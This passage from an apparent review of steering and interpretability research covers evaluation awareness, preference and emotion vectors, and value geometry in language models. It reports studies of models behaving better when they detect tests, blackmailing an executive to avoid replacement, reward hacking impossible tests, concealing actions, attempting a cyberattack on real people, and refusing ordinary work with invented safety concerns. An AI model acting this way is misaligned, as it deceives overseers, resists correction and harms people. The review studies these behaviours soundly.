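The kind of misbehaviour fits lost caution at least as well as a concealed aim. In the Sonnet 4.5 audits, the model went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios but did not start pursuing harmful goals unprompted. In Mythos Preview, the misbehaviour was mainly cooperation with misuse. A model that had become less suspicious of its users would behave this way. Even if test awareness does restrain the model, the model need not be scheming. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

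The file deletion is also ambiguous because the edited model deleted the evidence without reasoning about it, which is unusual when models misbehave without steering. Anthropic suggests that the edit either put the model into a mode where it took every available action without weighing the ethics, or made its reasoning somewhat worse. The case of the prohibited user data is harder to attribute to confusion, because the model stated the rule correctly before breaking it.

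Another control is to apply the same edit where the model shows little awareness of being tested. If the edit damages caution generally, misbehaviour should rise there too. The financial crimes test comes close to this, since Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing in only 10 per cent of cases. Suppression left misaligned actions at zero, which is some evidence against general damage. But the model may have had unspoken awareness in the other cases, and the scenario may have offered too little to tempt even a less cautious model. A better version would use realistic tasks in which neither the model's output nor its activations show awareness of being tested.

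Researchers can also test, without editing the model, whether natural variation in awareness predicts its behaviour. Anthropic collected ten responses from the earlier Sonnet 4.5 snapshot to each of the 100 honeypots. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the strength of the awareness features predicted misalignment better than chance, but only weakly. Damage from editing can't explain this result. It supports a real but small role for awareness in that snapshot, and Anthropic says the features leave most of the variation unexplained.

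The clearest test uses a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add type hints (optional notes about the kind of data a piece of code handles) more often when it was being evaluated. They then steered it with a vector made from the model before this training. The steered model wrote code as it did in deployment, even when the prompt contained a cue it had learned to associate with tests. So suppressing a model's recognition of a test can bring back behaviour that the recognition was hiding. Type hints have nothing to do with caution, so the experiment can't show what happens when recognition and caution are entangled. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probes the same way and applies them to six open models.

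Awareness of being tested doesn't always make models behave better, although everything above assumes that it does. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, adjusted awareness in three open models by adding a probe's direction to some of their weights or subtracting it. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, reducing awareness cut the share of answers in which Qwen3-32B reasoned about being tested from 13 per cent to zero, and increasing awareness raised it to 64 per cent. Yet the rate at which the models carried out the harmful requests did not change significantly. On tasks that called for tools, reducing awareness doubled the rate at which Qwen3 carried out harmful tasks with realistic details. But when the details were obviously made up, increasing awareness made the models more willing to do harm.

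A vector for test recognition may contain two different thoughts, "I am being graded" and "none of this is real." The second can lead a model to treat harmful actions as acceptable. In July 2026, during a test by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in many situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Suppressing the belief that a scenario is fake might therefore make some models more dangerous and others less so, and evaluators need to measure the effect on each model. They also can't assume that the model won't notice the edit, since *Steering Awareness*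 (2025) found that models can learn to detect steering.

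## Can steering change what a model prefers?

Suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested can change its behaviour by changing how it represents its situation. Other researchers have edited how favourably a model represents its options, which is closer to a preference. One reversed choice can't show whether they succeeded, because a changed plan would also reverse it. They need to measure preference across many options at once.

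### Turning choices into scores

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted such a measure to 23 language models. They compiled 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed each model two descriptions at a time, in both orders, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B".

Their formula allows for a model that chooses differently on different occasions. It treats the utility of an option x as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The difference between two such draws also follows a bell curve, so

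P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If every option has a variance of ½, the square root equals 1 and the formula reduces to the simpler one given earlier, Φ(μA − μB).

To fit the simpler version, a computer searches for the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. If n(x, y) is the number of times the model chose x over y, these scores maximise the sum, over all pairs in both directions, of

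n(x, y) · log Φ(μ(x) − μ(y)).

Suppose a model chooses 100 times between each pair of these three tasks: a maths problem, the story of the dog and the cat, and the tips on staying organized.

| Pair | Observed | Predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Maths over story | 69% | 66% |
| Story over tips | 69% | 66% |
| Maths over tips | 76% | 79% |

The best scores are about 0.40 for maths, 0 for the story and −0.40 for the tips. Only the gaps between scores matter, so we can set any one score to zero. The first two rows alone would imply that the model chooses maths over tips 84 per cent of the time. It did so only 76 per cent of the time, so the fit is a compromise between the three rows.

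If the model had instead chosen tips over maths 69 per cent of the time, its choices would have run in a circle. The best-fitting scores would then all be equal and would predict 50 per cent for every pair. Scores can therefore fail to describe a model's choices, and they fit small models worse than large ones. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly sampled triples formed a circle. The scores also partly predicted answers to open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models gave the answer with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

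### A direction that tracks preferences

The choices in *Utility Engineering* are hypothetical, since the model never receives what it chooses. Gilg and colleagues instead had the model choose between tasks and then carry out the one it chose. Their 6,000 tasks came from real ChatGPT conversations, everyday instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and requests that set one value against another. These tasks form about 18 million pairs, too many to test, so an algorithm selected pairs that had similar estimated scores and few comparisons so far. In the project's earlier report, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, about 15 comparisons per task were enough to produce stable utilities.

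They then showed the model each task by itself and recorded the activation at the end of the prompt. They trained a linear probe on 4,000 of the tasks to predict a task's utility from this activation, and used the probe's weights as the preference vector. Since each prompt contained only one task, the probe couldn't learn to detect "Task B" or "whichever option comes second". The table gives the correlation between the probe's predictions and the measured utilities.

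| Test | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Tasks on a topic left out of training | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The second row matters because a probe that had only learned to recognise mathematics would predict poorly on fiction. Gilg and colleagues also trained a probe for the same utilities on a text encoder, a separate network that turns text into a vector summarising its content. The encoder never chose between tasks, so its vectors should mostly describe the tasks themselves. For both models, this probe predicted the utilities less well than the original probe.

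Descriptions might still explain much of the probe's accuracy, so more informative tests keep the tasks fixed and change the preferences. Under prompts such as "You adore cheese" and "You hate cheese", changes in the probe's scores for cheese-related tasks correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. A subtler test used pairs of ten-sentence biographies that differed in only one sentence. In one pair, one character was fascinated by TED talks on AI and the other found them "painfully dull". When the researchers compared the two biographies in each pair, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

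Gilg and colleagues also tested the probe with the evil persona. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, inserted a compliant reply to each, and applied the probe at the end of the reply. With Gemma as its default assistant, the harmful versions scored 4.52 lower on average than the harmless ones. When a prompt told Gemma to play a man who enjoys cruelty, they scored 1.15 higher. On the same conversations, including the persona prompt, the text encoder's probe still scored the harmful versions lower, but the gap shrank from 3.23 to 1.01.

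The encoder can respond to instructions, since its ratings of true and false statements flipped when the model was instructed to lie. But under the evil persona, the gap cleanly reversed only on Gemma, and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message, and at both positions on Qwen, it shrank towards zero but did not reverse. The cheese and biography tests are therefore stronger evidence that the vector tracks evaluations, because they worked on both models.

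The probe may measure how the model evaluates more than tasks. Without further training, it also gave true statements higher scores than false ones, with the two groups about 1.9 standard deviations apart on Gemma and 1.3 on Qwen. "Preference vector" may therefore be too specific a name for this direction.

### Steering a choice between two tasks

Gilg and colleagues steered the two tasks offered to Gemma in opposite directions, which moved its rate of choosing one of them from about 1 to about 99 per cent. They edited layer 23, at strengths of up to 6 per cent of the usual activation length. Across the 150 pairs they tested, the effect was about as large when one task was harmful and the other harmless, so the edit could make the default assistant take on a request it would normally avoid.

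Steering only one task had about half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the vector could make Gemma avoid a task every time, but adding it made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose the task. Gilg and colleagues suspect that the model already rates most ordinary tasks so highly that there is little room to raise the ratings.

The effect of steering depended heavily on the layer. Steering worked best between layers 17 and 26, although the probe predicted utilities best at layer 32. In the earlier report, steering with a probe from layer 31 shifted choices by only about 17 percentage points, even on pairs where Gemma had no firm favourite. The difference in layer may explain much of why that effect was smaller.

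A patching experiment suggests why late edits have less effect. The researchers ran each pair of tasks in both orders and copied the activation at the end of the prompt from one run to the other. Copying it at a single layer had almost no effect up to layer 24, reversed more than half of the choices between layers 28 and 34, and had almost no effect again from layer 35. Gemma seems to rate the tasks while reading them, store a choice at the end of the prompt, and then act on it. In a smaller set of tests, copying all layers at once flipped about 84 per cent of choices when both runs contained the same tasks, and 31 per cent even when the second run had two unrelated tasks. The stored choice therefore includes a position as well as a particular task.

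Two results limit the conclusions we can draw from the 99 per cent figure. On Qwen, the probe predicted utilities even better than on Gemma, but steering moved choices by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 on Gemma, and much stronger edits did little more. This was a pilot with ten pairs, and Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components. Steering along a single direction tends to work less well on such models. Still, the pilot shows that a direction can predict preferences accurately without giving researchers much control over them.

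The second result is that removing the preference vector from every token (ablation) changed only 1 to 2 per cent of Gemma's choices, while removing random directions changed 3 to 25 per cent. Adding the vector can override a preference, but Gemma can evidently arrive at the same choices without it.

### Does the task look better, or only different?

An edit that makes Gemma choose the tips over the story might have raised Gemma's rating of the tips, or it might have made them look like a maths problem, which Gemma already rates highly. In the second case, Gemma's preferences would be unchanged.

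Gilg and colleagues answer that the vector follows changes in preference when the tasks stay the same, so it carries a rating and not just a description. This is good evidence about what the probe measures, but some of their other experiments suggest that editing along the same direction may change more than the rating. When they subtracted the vector throughout a conversation, Gemma refused ordinary requests and cited safety concerns it had made up.

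A more controlled experiment used long business prompts. In one, a finance chief wants help with an email that tips off a friend about an unannounced acquisition, and a matching harmless version replaces the tip with a routine detail. Without steering, Gemma never raised an ethical problem with the harmless versions. When the researchers subtracted the vector on the routine detail, Gemma reported a nonexistent problem in 49 per cent of trials, compared with 2 per cent when they subtracted it on a neutral passage elsewhere in the prompt. The edit may have made the detail look improper, or it may have lowered Gemma's rating, and Gemma then invented a reason to match. The replies alone fit both explanations.

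Even a pure change of rating wouldn't show that Gemma's values had changed. Adding the vector to the tips raises the rating of that one task in that one prompt. If Gemma had come to value orderliness more, it should also favour other tasks that involve orderliness, without any edits to their tokens. The two-task experiment didn't test this.

### Whose preference does the vector edit?

Gilg and colleagues repeated the steering with Gemma playing six other characters: a mathematician, a strategist who craves influence, a contrarian, a slacker, the cruel man, and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. They used the vector they had trained on the default assistant. It shifted the choices of every character, moving the average share that went to the steered task from about 5 to about 95 per cent.

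The assistant's probe also predicted the other personas' utilities better than the assistant's own utilities did. The evil persona's utilities correlate slightly negatively with the assistant's, yet the probe's predictions for that persona correlated at +0.24 with its measured utilities. This correlation is weak, but a probe that had learned only what the assistant likes should have produced a negative one.

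The effect of steering on open-ended answers depended on the character Gemma was playing. With the evil prompt but no steering, Gemma sometimes refused the role. Asked what makes a meaningful life, it declined to be sadistic and wrote about empathy and learning. With the vector added, it stayed in character and praised "a perfectly timed misfortune". On questions about itself, where it had nothing to refuse, steering raised the average evilness score a judge gave it from 3.14 to 4.9. For the default assistant, the score stayed at 1.02, near the bottom of the scale, at every steering strength.

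The vector seems to represent something like "good, from the point of view of the character now speaking", so an edit along it changes the evaluations of whichever character the model is playing. It doesn't represent a fixed character trait such as cruelty, as the directions in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* do, or a named human value such as security. Gilg and colleagues looked for a fixed set of preferences underlying all the personas and found no clear sign of one. Each probe's errors leaned towards the preferences of the persona it had been trained on, with no extra bias towards those of the default assistant.

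The vector also affects the default assistant. Adding it at 5 per cent of the usual activation length raised compliance with harmful requests from zero to 65 per cent, and some of the answers contained working ransomware. Adding it at 3 per cent raised compliance to 95 per cent with the evil prompt and 45 per cent with the default assistant.

The choices don't fit another possible explanation, that the vector just makes Gemma obey its persona prompt more faithfully, though this would explain why the evil persona became more evil. Adding the vector to a harmless task and subtracting it from a harmful one made the evil persona choose the harmless task, against its instructions. The effect also survived when the persona prompt was moved to an earlier turn, with choices still ranging from about 10 to 90 per cent. Strong positive steering even made the default assistant, which has no persona prompt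 to obey, turn down some requests as beneath it.

Gilg and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations, including that the vector makes a task more salient in the prompt. Salience alone wouldn't explain the invented ethical problems, but it could contribute to the choices.

A bigger limitation is that most of these personas came from prompts, while developers give a model its usual character through training. The evidence on trained personas is mixed. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the ordinary model transferred to all eleven characters that other researchers had trained into it. But when Gilg and colleagues trained a version of Qwen to be a sadist, the assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe correlated at +0.05 with the assistant's. The sadist's preferences were consistent, and a probe trained on its own choices predicted them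 at 0.71. Training had apparently encoded at least some of these preferences in a form that the assistant's vector didn't capture.

### Emotion vectors and preferred activities

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) starts with named emotions and then tests whether they affect a model's choices. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate". For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about a character who feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the fiftieth token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the average across all emotions from each emotion's average, and removed the main directions along which the model's activations vary on emotionally neutral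 texts.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user claimed to have taken the painkiller Tylenol, changing only the dose in the prompt from a safe amount to a deadly one strengthened "afraid" and weakened "calm" just before Claude's reply.

To measure preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities and asked Claude which of two it would prefer. Counting both orders, this made 64 × 63 = 4,032 pairs. They compared the scores Claude gave to the tokens "A" and "B", then summarised the results as Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. On the usual Elo scale,

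P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rx − Ry)/400)),

where R is an option's rating. "Be trusted with something important to someone" got 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated "blissful" more strongly tended to rank higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to rank lower (−0.74).

The researchers then added an emotion vector to the activations on the tokens of half the activities and measured all the preferences again. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by an average of 212 points and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if a steered and an unsteered activity had started level, the model would now choose the steered one about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile".

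The pattern across emotions suggests that these edits did more than disrupt the model, even though they were very large, at half the usual activation length across a range of middle layers. The researchers steered with 35 emotion vectors at the same strength, and the size and direction of the vectors' effects correlated at 0.85 with their original correlations with preference. General disruption would not be expected to produce that match. But Claude only had to name a letter and never did any of the activities, so the results concern what it says it prefers.

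Steering might change how Claude represents a task without changing what it prefers. This concern is more serious for the emotion vectors than for the preference vector, because the emotion vectors came from descriptions of characters in situations. Adding the "hostile" vector to "format data into tables" might make Claude represent the task as one that involves hostility. Claude would then avoid the task even though its attitude toward formatting tables hadn't changed.

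Peiris (2026) generalizes this worry in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*. The vectors may instead track features of a situation, such as how many options are left or whether anyone is watching, which correlate with emotions because people describe such situations in emotional language. Peiris cites the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, where emotion activity on preferred tasks correlated with arousal (the intensity of an emotion) at 0.35 to 0.43 across the models tested, but with valence (how pleasant the emotion is) at −0.14 to 0.22. This suggests that preferred tasks engage the models more but don't reliably activate more pleasant emotions.

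### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

Emotion vectors also changed what Claude did when it had no list of options to choose from. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, describes a test in which Claude plays an email assistant at a company. It learns from the emails that another system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of trials, though the released model rarely does so. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Crypto India Magazine's *Anthropic Finds ‘Emotion Vectors’ Inside Claude, And They’re Driving Dangerous Behavior* reports rates of 72 per cent with desperation and zero with calm.

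The effects of other emotions were hard to predict. Adding a moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but with a large amount, the model revealed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, perhaps because nervousness had made the model hesitate.

The other test used programming tasks that no honest solution could complete. In one, Claude had to add up lists of numbers within an impossible time limit, and it could pass only by exploiting a pattern that all the test lists shared. Developers call this reward hacking. In unedited runs, "desperate" became more active with each failure, peaked when Claude considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed. Adding "desperate" increased cheating, and adding "calm" reduced it. Crypto India Magazine reports that cheating rose from about 5 to 70 per cent as desperation increased, but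 the lower figure may come from steering against desperation rather than from the unedited model.

Subtracting the "calm" vector led Claude to cheat while writing things like "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Adding the "desperate" vector led to just as much cheating, but Claude's reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical. Peiris takes this composure as a sign that desperation wasn't the real cause and that the vector represents a situation with few options left. The argument isn't decisive, because a concept can be active without showing in the text. For example, Claude can think about oranges while copying a sentence about a painting. A result from Mythos Preview gives Peiris stronger support. Pleasant emotion vectors increased destructive actions, while unpleasant ones such as "paranoia" reduced them. A "perfectionist" vector, which represents a personality trait, also reduced them. Caution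 would explain the effects of "paranoia" and "perfectionist" better than unpleasantness does.

Peiris proposes running the emotion probes on episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing. Anthropic's published analysis of these episodes used sparse autoencoder features and written descriptions of activations. If the concealment features were strongly active and the emotion probes showed no change, something outside the emotion vectors would be responsible for the concealment.

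None of these results shows that Claude feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean behaviour that is modelled on that of a person with an emotion and caused by an internal representation of that emotion. They stress that this doesn't imply subjective experience. They also found that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, including a fictional character's, with no persistent activity that would amount to a mood.

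Attempts to reproduce the work on open models have confirmed the arrangement of the vectors more clearly than their effects. In Sonnet 4.5, the main axis of variation among the vectors correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reported peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two small models but didn't test steering. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) reported a similar arrangement in a version of Gemma with no assistant training, so the arrangement doesn't depend on that training. At least 52 per cent of the vectors in Gemma were most active on tokens that carry no concept, so they may not each represent a pure emotion.

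*Gemotions*, a replication on Gemma 4 31B, did include the blackmail test, with 100 trials per condition.

| Edit | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Calm subtracted | 91% |
| Desperation added | 89% |
| None | 86% |
| Calm added | 82% |

The order matches Anthropic's result, but chance alone could produce differences of three to five points from the unedited rate in samples of this size. The unedited rate was also already high, which left little room for an increase. Testing whether the vectors affect Gemma as strongly as they affected Claude would require a scenario with a lower starting rate.

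### Preferences between two empty labels

Appearance is easier to separate from value when the options have no content. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, gave models two meaningless labels, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The model visited each zone six times and wrote a few sentences about its "present experience" there. During visits to one zone, the researchers added a vector for positive or negative states, made from passages about states such as contentment and dread. They then switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in.

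Models tended to choose the zone where they had received positive steering and to avoid the one where they had received negative steering. But the steering also changed what they wrote, so a model that had described one zone as peaceful and the other as oppressive could have chosen simply by rereading its own words. When Berg and Kaiser had the models process the same transcripts again without steering, the words alone did affect the choice.

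Their second version keeps the words fixed. The model writes all its descriptions without steering, and the researchers then run the finished text through it again, adding the vector only on the tokens that belong to one zone. Models store intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, which attention heads draw on later. The edit therefore stays in the cache even though the text is identical and no steering is active when the model chooses. They measured the choice by

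m = log P(steered zone) − log P(other zone),

and subtracted the value of m for the same text with an unedited cache. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, give an m of 0.41, while equal probabilities give zero.

The hidden edit still moved choices in the expected direction, and higher doses moved them more. Random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects, centred near zero. The result was robust in five of the seven models. One of the exceptions was Gemma-3-27B, whose choices Gilg and colleagues controlled almost completely. This may be partly because Berg and Kaiser steered it at layer 31, outside the range where Gilg and colleagues' preference vector worked best, though they also used a different vector.

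Training seems to create the link between these states and choice. In versions of OLMo-2-32B saved at different stages of training, the effect was nearly absent before assistant training and small after the model had learned from example answers. It emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one.

The researchers also told OLMo that they had made an "adjustment" to its internals, without explaining what it did, and gave it tools to apply or remove the steering. OLMo regularly removed negative steering, more often at higher doses and more often than it removed random vectors. A model that simply sought out positive states should also have given itself positive steering, but OLMo showed no matching tendency to do so.

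Berg and Kaiser also tested whether the choices reflect a record of the model's own visits. When they changed the passages so that another person visited the zones, the effect stayed about the same size. The model's predictions shifted just as much when they asked it what a third person who had been to neither zone would choose. The model therefore seems to have stored the steering as a fact about the zone, something like "K7 is a pleasant place", which would matter to anyone choosing. If so, a model that had always favoured pleasant places would pick K7 without any change in what it values.

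## Do steering vectors for values fit together as human values do?

The experiments in the last section edited one preference or emotion at a time. A person's values are connected, so when one changes, others usually change too. If a steering vector captures a value, and not just a way of producing certain answers, it should also affect related values. A theory from psychology predicts which of them will rise and which will fall.

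### Values on a circle

In 1992 the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed that people across cultures recognise ten basic values, including benevolence, power and security. Each is a goal that guides choices in many situations, and people differ in how they rank them. He arranged the values in a circle, with similar motives next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Achievement is next to power because both serve the person's own interests, and it is opposite benevolence, which serves other people. The circle has four broad regions, with openness to change opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence, or concern for others. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided the circle into 19 narrower values in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*.

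The evidence comes from questionnaires that ask people how important each value is to them. Researchers correlate the ratings and plot the values so that strongly correlated ones are close together. *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations* (Coelho, Hanel and colleagues, 2018) cites support from 80 nations but adds that the pattern may not hold for everyone. A successful doctor, for instance, presumably needs both achievement and benevolence.

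If the theory applies to steering vectors, a benevolence vector should also make a model express universalism (concern for all people and nature) more and power less. It should point in a similar direction to the universalism vector and away from the power vector.

### How to score the match

In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions on 20 values, the refined 19 plus objectivity. They compiled 26,428 examples, each with a question, an answer that expresses one of the values, and a neutral answer. Almost all the examples came from arguments that people had labelled with values, and a language model wrote the neutral answers for those. The researchers sampled 200 examples per value and used them to make a vector with each of seven steering methods.

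Twenty evenly spaced values are 18 degrees apart. If two values are k steps apart by the shorter way round, their predicted similarity is

T = cos(k × 18°).

Caring for one's own group is one step from concern for equality and ten steps from dominance over others. If a model had only two numbers per token, its vectors might be (9, 5) for caring, (7, 7) for concern and (2, 3) for dominance. Subtracting their average, (6, 5), leaves (3, 0), (1, 2) and (−4, −2). This removes whatever all the vectors share, such as the difference between expressing any value and expressing none. Without the subtraction, concern would look closer to dominance (a cosine of 0.98) than to caring (0.96). Similarity is then measured by the cosines between the centred vectors.

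| Pair | Steps apart | Predicted similarity | Measured similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring and concern | 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Concern and dominance | 9 | −0.95 | −0.80 |
| Caring and dominance | 10 | −1.00 | −0.89 |

The main score is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the similarities. For n pairs without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σδ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where δ is the difference between a pair's predicted and measured rank. Here the two orders agree, so ρ is 1, even though the sizes differ. If the last two measured similarities changed places, ρ would fall to 0.5. The real test has 190 pairs, many with tied predictions, which share an average rank.

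### Two families of vectors

Four of the methods use activation statistics. One uses the difference of means, and another computes a similar difference in the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). SphericalSteer rotates activations towards the difference-of-means direction without changing their length. ODESteer moves activations in small steps towards the region where a classifier detects the value. The other three, OPT, BiPO and COLD-Steer, derive a vector from a training objective that rewards the right answer. In the table, "gain" is the percentage-point rise in how often the steered model picks the answer that expresses the target value over the neutral one.

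| Method | Qwen match (ρ) | Qwen gain | Llama match (ρ) | Llama gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |
| Raw activations, no steering | 0.22 | – | 0.24 | – |

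On Qwen3.5-9B, the two families steer about equally well, but only the vectors from activation statistics clearly match the circle. On Llama-3.1-8B, the three methods that best match the circle also steer far better than the rest, so only Qwen shows similar steering with different geometry.

Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that an averaged vector reflects the model's own arrangement of values, while optimisation can produce any direction that changes the answer. They suspect that the optimised vectors are shortcuts. That is plausible, but a low score doesn't prove it, because a cosine depends on the whole vector. Gurnee and colleagues found that a small part of a concept vector can produce most of its effect, so an optimised vector could contain the value along with a large irrelevant part that hides the match.

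Larger models tend to match the circle better. With difference of means, the score rises from 0.25 to 0.46 between the 0.8-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, and from 0.13 to 0.41 between the 1-billion and 12-billion versions of Gemma 3. But the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scores 0.38, below a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Small differences between models may not be meaningful, because Llama scores 0.37 in this comparison and 0.50 in the paper's comparison of methods.

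Instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, weakens the match. On Qwen, the SAE score drops from 0.51 to 0.33 and the difference-of-means score from 0.46 to 0.24. Some of the circular structure remains in assistants, though. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) made two vectors per value in instruction-tuned models, one from answers to ordinary questions and one from answers under a prompt that told the model to hold the value. The direction common to both vectors reproduced the four broad regions fairly well (R² of about 0.6 to 0.7), but the direction in which they differed did not. Their method first rotates the map to fit the circle as closely as possible, so these R² values aren't comparable with Spearman scores.

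### Does steering one value move the others?

Vectors with similar directions can have different effects, so Abootorabi and colleagues also steered the model towards each value and measured how its scores on the other 19 changed. Some vectors raise the scores for almost every value, and some values' scores are easy to raise. To correct for this, they subtracted the average change for each vector and for each tested value.

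After this correction, the vectors from activation statistics tended to transfer more to nearby values than to distant ones. For these vectors, the rank correlation between closeness on the circle and average transfer was 0.33 to 0.83 on Qwen and 0.43 to 0.99 on Llama. For the optimised vectors, it was 0.08 to 0.20 on Qwen and negative on Llama.

The paper concludes that steering towards a value suppresses its opposites, but the corrected scores support only a weaker claim, that opposites gain less than neighbours. Suppose the caring vector raises concern by 8 points and dominance by 2, and the correction subtracts an average of 5 from each. The corrected changes are +3 and −3, even though the model expresses dominance more than before.

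Across the 14 combinations of method and model, transfer correlated at 0.84 with the match to the circle and at 0.78 with the gain on the target value. With so few combinations, this difference is weak evidence that geometry predicts side effects better than ordinary steering success does.

### Is the circle in the model's values or in its language?

A model might reproduce the circle just from the meanings of value words. Across seven studies with 1,086 participants in Britain and Brazil, Coelho and colleagues asked people to judge only the meanings of values, and these judgments produced maps broadly like Schwartz's. In one study, 109 students rated the similarity of 16 values in 120 pairs, without saying how much they cared about any of them. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) reports that vectors summarising the text of questionnaire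 items recover value dimensions about as well as human answers do. A model's raw activations also match the circle to some extent before any steering.

Han and colleagues offer a partial reply. Their vectors, made from English text, changed answers to value questionnaires in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, so the vectors don't depend on English wording. On MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of choices in text-based games, steering towards power increased power-seeking and steering towards benevolence reduced it, so the vectors influence decisions as well as vocabulary. But a model that understands power could make power-seeking choices when steered without valuing power by default.

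The labels could also inflate the match, because the same argument can serve as an example of several values. The source collection has 9,324 arguments but yielded about 25,500 examples, so the arguments used appear under at least 2.7 values on average. If many of the same arguments illustrate both caring and concern, those two vectors will be similar however the model represents the values. *Value Portrait* (2025) found that when a text is strongly tied to two values in the same way, those values tend to be neighbours on the circle, and overlap between neighbours is the kind that would inflate the match.

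Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis on examples chosen to have a single label where possible, though only about half had just one. The SAE score on Qwen fell from 0.51 to 0.31, and the difference-of-means score on Llama fell from 0.50 to 0.43. The score for raw activations also fell, so the change of sample may explain part of the drop. Other changes had less effect. The SAE score on Qwen was 0.45 with entirely new examples and 0.44 when every question and answer was paraphrased. The optimised vectors scored between −0.09 and 0.12 in every version. The difference between the two families is therefore better established than the size of the match.

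Even 0.51 is a moderate correlation, since the predicted order accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the measured ranks. The reported p-value, below 10⁻¹³, overstates the certainty because its calculation assumes that the 190 pairs are independent, although each vector appears in 19 of them. But human questionnaires also reproduce the circle only approximately. Scoring human responses on the same scale would show how much of the shortfall is specific to the models.

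A model's values also don't have to follow a theory of human motivation. People may find power and benevolence hard to combine because they have limited time and money, but a language model doesn't have those limits. A vector that accurately represented an unusual value system would score badly on this test. For the same reason, the drop after instruction tuning could mean that training blurred the model's values or that it rearranged them around the role of an assistant.

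Moral foundations theory provides a second, limited check against human values. It groups care and equality in one family, and proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity in another. The theory doesn't arrange values in a circle, so Abootorabi and colleagues took the average cosine similarity between vectors in the same family and subtracted the average between vectors in different families, using 1,200 examples based on Reddit posts. The difference was 0.04 to 0.10 for vectors from activation statistics, about 0.001 for raw activations, and between −0.03 and 0.03 for optimised vectors. The two types of steering vector again give different results, but the differences are small and come without a significance test.

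### Steering towards a chosen profile

Related values that rise together are a nuisance for anyone who wants to emphasise just one. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, measured this on climate questions with four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to the future. Many of their value directions had cosines of 0.7 to 0.85 with each other, so steering along one also moved the activation along the others. Their correction chooses the strengths

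α = G⁻¹w,

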